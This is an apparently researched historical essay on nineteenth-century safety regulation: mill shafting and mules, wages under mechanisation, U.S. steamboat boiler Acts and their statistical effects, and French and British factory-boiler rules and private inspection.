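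The main fight was over the long iron shafts, often near the ceiling, that a mill's engine turned to drive the machines below through leather straps. A worker whose clothing caught on a shaft, or who got tangled in a loose strap, could be whirled round it. In the mid-1850s *Household Words*, the weekly magazine that Charles Dickens edited, estimated that there were about forty deaths a year and many serious injuries. The magazine was campaigning against the owners, and its figure can't be compared with other dangers without a count of the workers exposed. According to the same magazine, in Dickens Journals Online, the inspectors announced that they would enforce the whole Act from 1 June, a decade after Parliament had passed it. A delegation of manufacturers protested that the shafts posed little danger to prudent people.

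Owners also argued that wooden casings would fill with cotton dust and spread fires. An inspector named Howell answered with the example of a large factory at Hyde, where the manager had enclosed several hundred feet of shafting, according to a further article on Dickens Journals Online. After more than six months, Howell had a length of the casing taken down to check for dust. Many Yorkshire mills used a cheaper device, a hook that held a loose strap clear of the shaft. The inspector Alexander Redgrave reported that about 1,500 of the 2,000 factories in his district had fitted hooks or taken other precautions, and that in six months he had heard of no accident from a strap winding round a shaft. This is encouraging, but six months is a short time and he could count only reported accidents.

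In April 1855 the owners formed the National Association of Factory Occupiers to resist further regulation, as mill owners later did over boiler inspection. Magistrates had disagreed about whether the Act required owners to fence shafts high above the floor. According to *Factory bill*, a history of the Factory Acts, a court ruled in 1856 that it did, and the association promptly obtained a new Act that reversed the ruling. Owners then had to fence such gearing only where women, young persons or children were liable to touch it.

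The rule about self-acting machines lasted longer. The UK Parliament's *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* still restricted working between their parts, and later laws also covered the layout of the room. Under the *Factories Act 1937*, a moving carriage could not come within 18 inches of a fixed structure where people might pass. Mills developed their own routine for cleaning. The minder stopped the mule with the carriage fully out, the piecers ran bent double along its length, and he restarted it only when he could see both standing in agreed places. Later legislation allowed entry to the gap only when the carriage was stopped in that position.

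### Who gained, and when

The best wage evidence is for weavers, whose trade the power loom destroyed. Acemoglu and Johnson compiled these figures for the cotton industry, in shillings (s) and pence (d), with 12 pence to the shilling.

| | Workers, 1806 | Weekly pay, 1806 | Workers, 1820 | Weekly pay, 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 20s 0d | 240,000 | 8s 3d |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 10s 1d | 126,000 | 10s 4d |

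Adjusted for prices, weavers' pay fell by more than half and factory pay by about a tenth. The number of weavers still rose, partly because few other jobs were available. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that cotton factory workers saw little further gain until about 1850.

Acemoglu and Johnson connect this history with the economist David Ricardo's change of mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor", but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing that view. The key distinction is between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Output per worker rose sharply, but the factory owner had no reason to hire fifteen times as many people or to pay the boy fifteen times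 as much. Wages rise when machinery creates enough new work elsewhere, which in Acemoglu and Johnson's account happened on a large scale only with the railways and heavy industry.

A second point, taken from the historian E. P. Thompson, is about power. Home weavers had chosen their own hours, and many kept weaving at home for less than a factory paid. Workers could also do little to claim a share of the profits, since the law restricted unions and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832.

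Other economic historians are more optimistic about wages in general, though not about the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson report that between 1770 and 1833 average real wages rose by 21 per cent on Charles Feinstein's figures and by 40 per cent on Gregory Clark's. Even the higher figure is only about half a per cent a year. Joel Mokyr reads Ricardo's new chapter less gloomily, as allowing that higher productivity would eventually increase saving and the demand for labour. But Mokyr and his colleagues note that, by many estimates, the gains took longer than an average working life to reach labourers.

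Another dispute concerns the people who spun by hand before the mule. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought the growing trade soon absorbed displaced spinners, many of them as weavers. In the British Academy's *Stranded spinsters*, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider call the destruction of hand spinning an earlier and more significant case of technological unemployment than handloom weaving. They suggest that historians had neglected it partly because almost all the spinners were women and children working at home. If they are right, the first wave of spinning machinery was much more painful than Ricardo believed in 1817.

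None of these figures isolates the effect of the self-actor, which arrived after the weavers' pay had collapsed. Average factory pay could also have stayed flat while Lazonick's minders were well paid, because most early factory workers were women and children on far lower wages. In Lancashire the self-actor seems to have benefited the owners and the men who kept their jobs minding a pair of mules, while the women Ure had expected to replace those men mostly never got the chance.

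## Steamboat boilers in the United States

Congress passed its first law on steamboat boilers in 1838, six years before Parliament made British mill owners fence their machinery. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the 1838 law as the first federal safety regulation in the United States. Congress replaced most of it in 1852 and rewrote the rules again in 1871.

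Most of the evidence comes from the "western rivers", the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, where boats used simple high-pressure engines. These engines burned a lot of fuel, which was plentiful there, and needed little capital or skill, which were scarce. A boat might have as many as seven boilers, each a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across. A fire burned at one end, and the hot gases passed through two flues, tubes that ran through the water inside the boiler.

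### Why boilers burst at landings

In December 1850 the steamboat Knoxville blew up at a wharf in New Orleans. Bernhardt retells the account of a captain whose boat was about to leave the same wharf. Two of the Knoxville's four boilers burst and threw the other two in opposite directions, one of them through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and into the ladies' cabin of another. The Knoxville's iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third.

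Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a landing. Getting up steam again after each stop took time, so crews kept the fires burning while passengers and freight came aboard. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did.

Water in the boiler kept the iron from overheating. At 110 lb per square inch, water boils at about 344 °F, and iron with water behind it stays fairly close to that temperature even over a fierce fire. At a landing the engine stopped taking steam, so the pressure rose until steam escaped through the safety valve, and the idle pump could not replace the lost water. If the level fell below the top of a flue, the bare iron overheated and weakened, and it could give way at a pressure the boiler had held safely all day. Engineers knew from experience that low water was associated with explosions, but few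 knew why.

The solution was a pump with its own small steam engine, which could feed the boilers while the paddle wheels were stopped. Rivermen called it the "doctor" because it cured the boilers' ills, and it came into wide use just before 1852. An engineer still had to watch the water level because the doctor did not sense it, but he could now keep the fires burning at a landing without letting the boilers run low.

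### The Franklin Institute experiments

The explosion of the Aetna in New York harbour in 1824 killed 13 people, and the House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure steamboat engines. The proposal died because members had little time left in the session and almost no information about boilers, according to Invention & Technology. A ban might have missed the main danger. By 1832, explosions of low-pressure boilers, mostly on eastern boats, had injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones, according to Langlois and colleagues.

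In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute to run experiments. Historians regard the payment as the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and deliberately blew some up in a quarry outside Philadelphia.

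Bache's team disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they injected. This contradicted another popular theory, that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler.

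These results were useful to lawmakers because an inspector could check the quality of the iron and whether the pumps could keep the water up, but could not check for a mysterious gas. The team also criticised the usual way of finding the water level, which was to open small taps at different heights and see whether water or steam came out.

The institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. The report influenced the 1838 Act, but few rivermen knew of it, and people were still arguing about the causes of explosions when Congress debated how to improve the Act. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a new report with long extracts from the institute's work, and the government printed 10,000 copies. Printing more copies did not guarantee that people would read them. On the day the Knoxville exploded, a boy had offered its engineer a pamphlet on explosions,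 and the engineer had replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books.

### The Act of 1838

The Moselle, which held the record for the fastest trip between Cincinnati and St Louis, left a landing at Cincinnati on 25 April 1838, and moments later all four of her boilers exploded. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, reports about 150 dead or missing out of perhaps 260 to 280 passengers. The Senate had already passed a boiler bill that year, and the disaster led the House to act. The resulting *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July.

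Under the Act, federal district judges appointed inspectors when owners applied for them. An inspector had to examine the boilers every six months and certify whether, in his opinion, they were "sound and fit for use". The Act did not prescribe any test or limit the pressure. The inspector's only pay was the $5 the owner gave him for each inspection, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection practically useless without a pressure test. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* adds that the judges knew no more about boilers than Congress did, and that people who did know about boilers tended to have a stake in making them, which disqualified them as inspectors.

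The Act required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure close to its level under way, or pay a $200 penalty. This addressed the pressure but not the water level, which fell as steam escaped while the pump stood idle. An 1832 bill that would have required an adequate supply of water during stops had failed.

The Act relied mostly on punishment after an accident. Anyone employed on a boat was guilty of manslaughter if their negligence killed someone, and faced up to ten years of hard labour. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. The rule was sensible in principle, since an explosion destroyed much of the evidence and the owner knew more about the boiler than any passenger. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in one case and found that the owners had not disproved negligence. But few victims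 sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

### The Act of 1852

*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, reports seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress acted again. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so many of the 700 must have died on other waters or in other kinds of accident.

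In August 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a new inspection system for passenger steamers. In each main port a customs officer, a federal judge and a supervising inspector chose two local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers. Owners still paid between $20 and $35 a year for inspections, depending on the size of the boat, although Langlois and colleagues write that the 1852 Act met western owners' demand that the government pay. The fees now went to the Treasury, which paid the inspectors fixed salaries, so an inspector no longer lost income by refusing a certificate.

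Once a year the inspectors filled each boiler with water and pumped up the pressure. The test pressure for a high-pressure boiler had to reach one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails such a test usually leaks or splits instead of exploding. The test could show weak plates and seams, but not what would happen if the flues ran dry over a fire.

The Act set 110 lb per square inch as the highest working pressure for a new boiler 42 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors had to rate other boilers by comparing their strength with this standard. The comparison rests on a simple formula. If p is the pressure, d the diameter and t the thickness of the plate, steam pushes the two halves of each inch of the cylinder apart with a force of p × d, and two thicknesses of plate hold them together. The stress in the plate is therefore

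stress = p·d / 2t.

For the standard boiler, the stress is 110 × 42 / 0.5 = 9,240 lb per square inch. A boiler 48 inches across with the same plate reaches that stress at about 96 lb, so its rating should have been lower. Smaller boilers could not go much above the standard pressure, because the test pressure could not exceed 165 lb, one and a half times 110. Congress later amended the law to limit all boilers to 150 lb and require extra safety valves.

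The Act let inspectors take one safety valve out of the crew's control if they thought it necessary, although Langlois and colleagues describe a locked valve as compulsory. Anyone who intentionally loaded or obstructed a valve faced a $200 penalty and up to 18 months in prison, even if he was following orders.

The Act now required an ample supply of water in the boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not", enough to cover the flues by at least four inches. This performance standard did not name the doctor pump, but a pump driven by the main engine could not meet it, because the engine stopped at landings. If the water fell to less than three inches above the flues through anything but unavoidable accident, the engineer could be liable to a $100 fine even if no boiler exploded.

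Engineers and pilots now needed a yearly licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence. Owners had pushed for this too. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing moved some of the cost of choosing and training engineers from owners to the government and the engineers. Owners also won a change in liability. According to Langlois and colleagues, owners no longer had to disprove negligence after every explosion, but they had to pay in full if the harm came from a breach of the Act or a defect they knew about.

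Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to make rules for the local boards. They also collected evidence on safety devices and the causes of explosions, and the Treasury passed this evidence to Congress with proposals for further laws.

The rules took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that most boats had not prepared and that some captains, pilots and engineers had signed a petition against the law. The magazine had no sympathy, noting that every company had had time to comply. The Act also left large gaps in coverage. In August 1853, in Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, the chief inspector of one district drew attention to the exemption for ferries and tugs. Boats that carried only freight stayed under the 1838 system.

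### The Evans safety guard

The 1852 Act required each high-pressure boiler to carry a fusible alloy, which led to a long fight with the engineers. On the outer boilers, the alloy had to melt at the temperature of steam at the highest permitted pressure, and on the inner boilers, at the temperature of steam 10 lb above that. For a limit of 110 lb, these temperatures are about 344 °F and 350 °F, so chemists had to make alloys accurate to within a few degrees. An alloy that melted slightly early would release steam from a boiler operating within the legal limit. On new boilers, Congress allowed the alloys to melt at the temperatures of steam 10 lb and 20 lb above the limit.

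The Treasury preferred to use the alloy in the Evans safety guard, a self-acting alarm that Cadwallader Evans of Pittsburgh had perfected in 1850. Bernhardt traces the guard to the government-funded research at the Franklin Institute. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats. Officials regarded it as insurance against incompetent or careless engineers.

The engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances", and thought that they took away control of the machinery. They began resisting openly in 1859, and the guards were out of use by the early 1860s. Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well, so the engineers may have been right about the device even if their motives were mixed. The case may therefore differ from the one at Greenwich, where enginemen defeated a safety device with a spanner on the valve.

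### The Sultana and the Act of 1871

On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded and burned on the Mississippi near Memphis. She was carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025) gives estimates ranging from 1,500 to more than 1,800 deaths. That is about three times as many as boiler explosions killed on the western rivers between 1853 and 1860, according to figures from Langlois and colleagues.

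The law already prohibited much of what went wrong. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that a boilermaker refused to patch one of the Sultana's boilers without more extensive repairs, then gave in under pressure from the crew. It blames the disaster on weak enforcement and on corruption in the contracts to carry the soldiers. The criticism is fair, but better enforcement of the boiler rules alone would not have prevented the overcrowding that made the explosion so deadly.

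Congress responded six years later with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*. It put a single supervising inspector-general in charge of the whole service and gave the supervising inspectors' rules the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them.

| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose local inspectors | District judges | A customs officer, a judge and a supervising inspector | The same three, but only with the supervising inspector's agreement |
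| Who paid | The owner paid the inspector $5 a visit | The owner paid the Treasury $20–35 a year, and inspectors got salaries | The owner paid $25 a year or more, and fees funded the service |
| Yearly water-pressure test | None | One and a half times working pressure | The same |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 lb for a standard new boiler | For boilers of newly inspected plate, a stress of one sixth of the plate's strength |
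| Safety valves | Crew opened one at stops | Inspectors could lock one | Inspectors could lock one and had to check the weights |
| Penalty for loading a valve | None specified | $200 and up to 18 months in prison | $200 and up to 5 years in prison |
| Licences | None | Engineers and pilots | Captains and chief mates as well |
| Liability | Owner had to disprove negligence | Owner paid for breaches and known defects | The same |
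| Central supervision | None | Nine supervising inspectors | An inspector-general and a board with binding rules |

(The test ratios are for high-pressure boilers. Low-pressure boilers could work at up to three quarters of their test pressure.)

The new limit allowed higher pressure in boilers made of stronger iron. Manufacturers had to stamp each plate with its tensile strength, the pull at which it breaks. By the formula above, a 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate could carry about 99 lb if the plate was stamped 50,000 lb per square inch, and about 119 lb if it was stamped 60,000. The limit was a fifth higher for boilers with drilled rivet holes and a double row of rivets along their length.

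The 1871 Act also changed the purpose of the fusible plug, which now had to melt from the heat of the furnace when the water fell too low. The Act specified tin from Banca in the Dutch East Indies. Tin melts at about 449 °F, roughly 100 degrees above the temperature of the steam, so nobody needed to mix an alloy with a melting point accurate to a few degrees. Because tin is a single metal, it also could not lose an ingredient under pressure, as the alloys had.

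To deal with tampering, the Act required each boat to carry another new device, a register that recorded every time the steam pressure exceeded the limit. Inspectors kept it locked away from the crew. Until then, an engineman who hung an extra weight on a valve could take it off before the inspector arrived. Congress also extended the system to ferries, tugs and freight boats. It barred people from working as inspectors if they had a financial interest in a device the Act required, and made owners and inspectors liable for manslaughter if their misconduct killed someone.

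### Whether the Acts reduced explosions

In 1966 the historian John G. Burke described this history as failure followed by reform. As Langlois and colleagues summarise his argument, Americans had believed that an entrepreneur's self-interest was enough to protect the public, but after boiler explosions killed thousands, that belief gradually gave way under public outcry and pressure from people with technical knowledge. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that the explosions killed about 3,270 people nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

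Langlois and colleagues agree that the 1852 Act helped, but dispute that the unregulated system was failing. They cite new estimates of travel on the western rivers. Counting passengers and crew, travel grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to nearly 1,800 million in 1851, while explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.080 to 0.006. Multiplying the two gives 4 explosions in 1825 and 10 in 1851, so newspapers had more disasters to report even as travel became much safer per mile.

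The first figure is uncertain because it rests on only four explosions, and one more would have raised it by a quarter. The decline was also less steady than Langlois and colleagues suggest, since most of it came before 1840. Their figures average 0.0104 for 1839 to 1845 and 0.0082 for 1846 to 1852, a fall of only about a fifth. So Burke's reformers had some reason to think progress had slowed.

Langlois and colleagues estimated the law's effect by fitting an equation to the logarithm of each year's explosion rate. Its inputs were the year, the average age of the boats, the average number of people aboard, and a term that is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853. The coefficient of that last term is −1.049, and e^(−1.049) is about 0.35, so the explosion rate after the Act was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would predict. The equivalent coefficient for deaths, −1.755, corresponds to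 a drop of about 83 per cent.

A similar term for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant. The explosion rate fell by more than half between the four years up to 1838 and the next four, but in the equation that fall is part of the longer decline. Comparing only those two periods could therefore lead someone to credit the Act, whose inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent.

Langlois and colleagues then projected from the years before the Act what would have happened without it. The first two columns of figures are their rates per million person-miles, and the last two show those rates converted into numbers of explosions.

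| Year | Actual rate | Projected rate | Actual explosions | Projected explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.00218 | 0.00950 | 5 | 22 |
| 1855 | 0.00289 | 0.00750 | 7 | 18 |
| 1857 | 0.00142 | 0.00573 | 4 | 16 |
| 1860 | 0.00216 | 0.00373 | 6 | 10 |

Over all eight years, the projection implies about 131 explosions, but only 47 occurred. The gap narrows with time because the projected rate keeps falling while the actual rate stays fairly level. This could mean that the Act sped up improvements that boat owners would have made anyway, or that the projection becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the data. Deaths rose again, from about 36 a year in 1855–57 to about 115 in 1858–60.

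The paper is a first draft with some errors. Two of its tables disagree about the rates for 1854 and 1856. A test of whether the same equation fits the years before and after the Act subtracts a number it should add. The correct result of about 3.9, instead of 5.3, still exceeds the threshold of 2.7. These errors do not change the conclusion, but eight years with 3 to 10 explosions each is a small sample.

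A bigger problem is that several other things changed at about the same time. Doctor pumps, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends spread around 1850, and the Patent Office report had just come out. Between 1840 and 1860 the share of boats with five or more owners also fell from 32 to 14 per cent, and a single owner probably had more reason to supervise the engineer closely. The Act probably hastened some of these changes by requiring gauges and a water supply at landings, so the effects of the law and the equipment cannot be separated in the data.

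Langlois and colleagues repeated their before-and-after comparison using other years as the dividing line. They found no significant effect at 1848 or 1850, and weaker effects at 1854 and 1856 than at 1852. This is some evidence that the Act, particularly the yearly pressure test, caused the change, because the gradual spread of pumps and gauges would be less likely to produce a sharp change around 1852.

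Langlois and colleagues nevertheless suggest that federal research may have improved safety more than the regulations did. Their results give this little support, since they found no clear improvement in 1850, just after the government printed 10,000 copies of the findings. The research may have saved more lives through the 1852 Act, whose rules on low water and iron quality addressed dangers that Bache's team had studied.

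## Factory boilers in France and Britain

France regulated factory boilers in 1823, fifteen years before the U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat law. Britain had far more boilers but left their condition to the owners until 1902. To judge the American steamboat law of 1852, historians had to project what would have happened without it. For factory boilers, they can compare two neighbouring countries that ran similar machines under different rules, as Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* does.

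### From a ban to a device

In March 1822, after Paris newspapers reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the French interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any dwelling, which in practice kept them out of cities. *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014) recounts that the Paris health council refused to apply the ban. The council argued that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by loading its safety valve, so the ban threatened every steam engine. High-pressure engines also did two or three times as much work with the same amount of coal. The council tried accepting an owner's promise not to exceed two atmospheres, but the prefect of police insisted that safety had to be built into the machine.

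The minister gave way and consulted the Academy of Sciences, whose committee included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the physicist André-Marie Ampère. The committee assumed that workers caused the accidents and proposed devices that workers could not defeat. In October 1823 the *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* made these devices compulsory on boilers working above two atmospheres, counting normal air pressure as one.

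Each boiler had to have two safety valves, either of which could release the steam on its own. The stoker could adjust one, but the other sat under a locked grille, and the head of the works kept the key. The boiler also needed two fusible plates, which were discs of soft alloy set into its top. One had to give way at 10 °C above the steam's normal temperature. The other, twice as wide and also under the grille, had to give way at 20 °C above it.

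Steam over boiling water has a definite temperature at each pressure, so the plates were a further limit on pressure. The Academy's table, which officials printed with the *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*, gives 154 °C for steam at 5 atmospheres. The plates on a 5-atmosphere boiler therefore opened at 164 °C and 174 °C, which correspond to about 6.5 and 8 atmospheres.

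The state's mining engineers tested each boiler at the maker's works. They had the plates cast in front of them and stamped with their melting point, then had the boiler filled with water and pumped up to five times its working pressure. If the boiler held, they attached a copper disc showing the permitted pressure. They had the screw heads filed flat to remove the slots and punched a fleur-de-lis over each head. At least once a year, an engineer had to visit every boiler in use and press for the removal of any that had become dangerous.

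### A formula for thickness

Testing a boiler at five times its working pressure could weaken it even if it passed, because iron strained too close to its breaking point may lose strength without cracking. In May 1828 a new ordinance cut the test to three times the working pressure for boilers of wrought iron or rolled copper, but makers had to use plates thick enough to withstand the test without losing strength.

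The *Direction générale des Ponts et Chaussées et des Mines*, which supervised the engineers, explained how to calculate that thickness in its *Circulaire du 16 juillet 1828 à MM. les Préfets des départemens*. Let t be the thickness in millimetres, d the inside diameter in centimetres, and n the working pressure in atmospheres. Then

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3.

The formula uses n − 1 because the outside air pushes back at one atmosphere. The extra 3 mm, added at any pressure, allows for what the iron loses through bending, heat and wear. A boiler 100 cm across working at 5 atmospheres needs iron 10.2 mm thick (0.018 × 100 × 4 = 7.2 mm, plus 3 mm).

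Plate thickness also had an upper limit, because the fire badly damaged plates thicker than about 14 mm. A boiler that would have needed thicker plates had to be narrower or work at a lower pressure. At 8 atmospheres, the maximum permitted diameter was 87.3 cm.

These figures were cautious. The circular specified plates that could resist three times the test pressure, or nine times the working pressure (Fressoz says ten). The standard American steamboat boiler of 1852, 42 inches across and working at 110 lb per square inch, had plates a quarter of an inch (6.35 mm) thick. The French formula would have required 17.4 mm. That exceeds the 14 mm limit, so a boiler of this diameter could have worked at no more than about 84 lb per square inch in France.

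Fressoz believes this was the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object. The ordinance itself required only sufficient thickness, which is a performance standard, and the circular offered its figures as a guide for judging whether a boiler was thick enough. But the engineers could refuse a thin boiler even if it passed the pressure test, so for most makers the formula probably worked as a design standard.

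### Why France acted early

France had only about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s, and Fressoz thinks this made early rules possible. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament first considered regulating them in 1817. Making owners rebuild them would have been impractical, and exempting existing boilers would have been unfair to anyone buying a new one.

Politics also shaped regulation in both countries. The Revolution had abolished the French trade guilds, which used to define good workmanship, and officials trusted mathematicians to find a single best design for the whole country. British owners objected to inspectors entering private property. They also argued that rules would soon be out of date, and that any sensible owner would already try to prevent explosions.

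The French standard also settled whether high-pressure boilers could operate in cities, by allowing them under certain conditions. Factory owners wanted to be near their customers, because moving goods by land was expensive before the railways, while their neighbours feared for their safety and the value of their houses. The 1823 ordinance gave the neighbours some protection. The boiler room had to have at least 27 times the volume of the boiler, with light window frames that opened outwards, and nobody could live or work above it. On the side facing a neighbour's wall, the owner had to leave a two-metre gap and build a wall a metre thick. Even so, a boiler that the minister had banned within 70 metres of a house could now operate a few metres from one.

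The regulation of gas followed much the same pattern. The engineer Antoine Pauwels had built a gas-holder in Paris ten times larger than any in London, which horrified its wealthy neighbours. The Academy modelled many of its precautions on Pauwels's gas-holder and set no limit on size, which let companies build equally large ones in other French cities.

### Objections to the locked valve

The Société industrielle de Mulhouse, an influential association of manufacturers, refused to apply the rules strictly because nobody at the boiler could check whether the locked valve had stuck. The government knew of this danger. With the 1823 ordinance it published instructions, which owners had to post in the workshop, telling stokers to lift the valve lever from time to time. Only the owner could lift the locked valve, and the instructions urged him to inspect it daily. If he neglected it and the pressure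 rose, a fusible plate would melt, and work would stop until he could replace the plate.

Enginemen also objected because the locked valve and the plates took away their authority over the machine. Fressoz cites a steamboat mechanic who said captains had ordered him to do things he knew were dangerous, and who wanted the right to refuse. The French lock did not solve this problem, because it kept the valve from the stoker and gave the key to his employer.

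An 1830 manual from the École centrale, an engineering school in Paris, warned that following the rules protected owners legally but that most accidents came from poor maintenance. The rules may also have shifted blame to the workers, because an engineer investigating an explosion caused by worn plates had to explain why he had not noticed them on his yearly visit. According to Fressoz, French engineers blamed workers for a third of explosions and British inspection bodies for a tenth. The British also had a motive, since insurers sold more policies if owners were responsible for explosions.

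Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 an engineer in the Haut-Rhin, the department that includes Mulhouse, found fusible plates on only four of its twenty boilers. Breaches were so common that judges did not consider a breach enough to convict an owner after an explosion.

### The Manchester association

Britain had no official count of boilers, but the engineers who gave evidence to Parliament in 1870 had records of explosions. Bartrip reproduces these records in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*.

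| Decade | Recorded explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

The early figures are almost certainly too low, and the spread of steam power explains part of the rise. But Bartrip finds that from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. A factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

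The Factory Act of 1844 required owners to fence machinery but did not cover boilers. The only official inquiry into a boiler accident was a coroner's inquest, which was held only if somebody had died. Jurors usually knew nothing about boilers and returned a verdict of accidental death. In 1869 a jury in Oxford asked for a scientific investigation, but the coroner had no authority to pay for one. The Home Office and the Board of Trade, the department that dealt with railway and shipping accidents, each said the other was responsible for boilers.

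William Fairbairn, one of Britain's best-known engineers, proposed that factory owners should employ their own inspectors. In January 1855 he and 271 steam users formally founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members within 35 miles of the city paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The inspectors reported on the boilers' condition but could only advise. Fairbairn said openly that one purpose of the association was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

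The association would not insure boilers. Its committee thought insurance would cause "a carelessness which the committee think should be punished rather than rewarded". This is an early statement of what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Customers disagreed because the association lost nothing if an inspected boiler burst.

### The insurers

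In 1859 the association's chief inspector left to start a company that offered both inspection and insurance. Grace's Guide identifies him as Robert Longridge, a former head of locomotives at an ironworks, and the company as the Steam Boiler Assurance Co. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association never reached 2,000 in that decade. In 1864 the association gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which was effectively insurance.

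The company charged £1 a year for each boiler, of which 17 shillings paid for inspection and only 3 shillings for insurance. This was less than the association's original subscription. Bartrip notes that many owners insured for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get cheap inspection, so payouts could also be small. If two in 10,000 insured boilers exploded each year, the expected annual payout on a £100 policy would have been about 5 pence, compared with a premium of 3 shillings (36 pence).

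These figures help explain why Fairbairn's fear was exaggerated. An owner who might lose his factory, his output and possibly his life did not become reckless for £100. Insurers also had an interest in preventing explosions, and their inspectors recorded corrosion and proposed repairs. But insurers had less to lose on small policies, and Bartrip reports that they sometimes did not inspect boilers covered by them.

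The insurers also had little power over their customers. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told Parliament in 1870 that his company could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. Some of the boilers it rejected stayed in use, occasionally with disastrous results. Its chief engineer, Henry Hiller, said that most owners did not want to stop production for an internal examination, so the company had to either stop insuring them or inspect only the outside of the boiler.

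### Parliament's refusal

In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill for compulsory boiler inspection under the Board of Trade. The private inspection bodies opposed it, directors of one insurance company came to London to lobby, and the MPs withdrew the bill without a debate. The next year Parliament set up a select committee on boiler explosions. Its chairman sat on the committee of the Manchester association, nine members represented Lancashire constituencies, and four were cotton spinners.

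In 1871 the committee rejected compulsory inspection. It considered that inspection could prevent too few explosions to justify the requirement, and that official inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. The second reason resembled Fairbairn's argument against insurance.

The committee did want the law to hold owners responsible. It proposed that after an explosion, the owner should have to prove that the cause was beyond his control, much as American steamboat owners had to disprove negligence under the 1838 Act. It also proposed that an injured worker should no longer lose his case because a fellow worker was at fault. At the time, few workers could afford to sue, and those who did usually lost. A boiler-maker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". But the bill to carry out the main proposals ran out of parliamentary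 time in 1871 and made no progress in 1872.

From 1875 the Trades Union Congress repeatedly called for the government to examine and certify the people in charge of boilers. Its members thought that misuse caused most explosions and that inspecting boilers would not prevent misuse. They also suspected employers of opposing certificates because qualified men would cost more.

### The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882

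An explosion that killed 16 people at Batley in Yorkshire helped revive the question. The owner had bought the boiler second-hand, worked it for 25 years, and put a large stone on the safety valve to raise the pressure. The coroner's jury called the explosion an accident, but the Home Secretary ordered a scientific inquiry. A court then sent the owner to prison for 12 months for manslaughter.

Hugh Mason, a mill owner who had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association, told this story to the House of Commons in February 1882, according to Hansard. He assured members that his association inspected the high-pressure boilers that were more or less under the chamber. His bill provided for an official inquiry after every explosion. He hoped the publicity would persuade owners to accept inspection voluntarily. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade,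 supported the bill, saying that inquiries into railway accidents and shipwrecks had worked well. Another MP, Mr Mac Iver, replied that inquiries already existed and that nothing in the bill gave owners a reason to have their boilers inspected.

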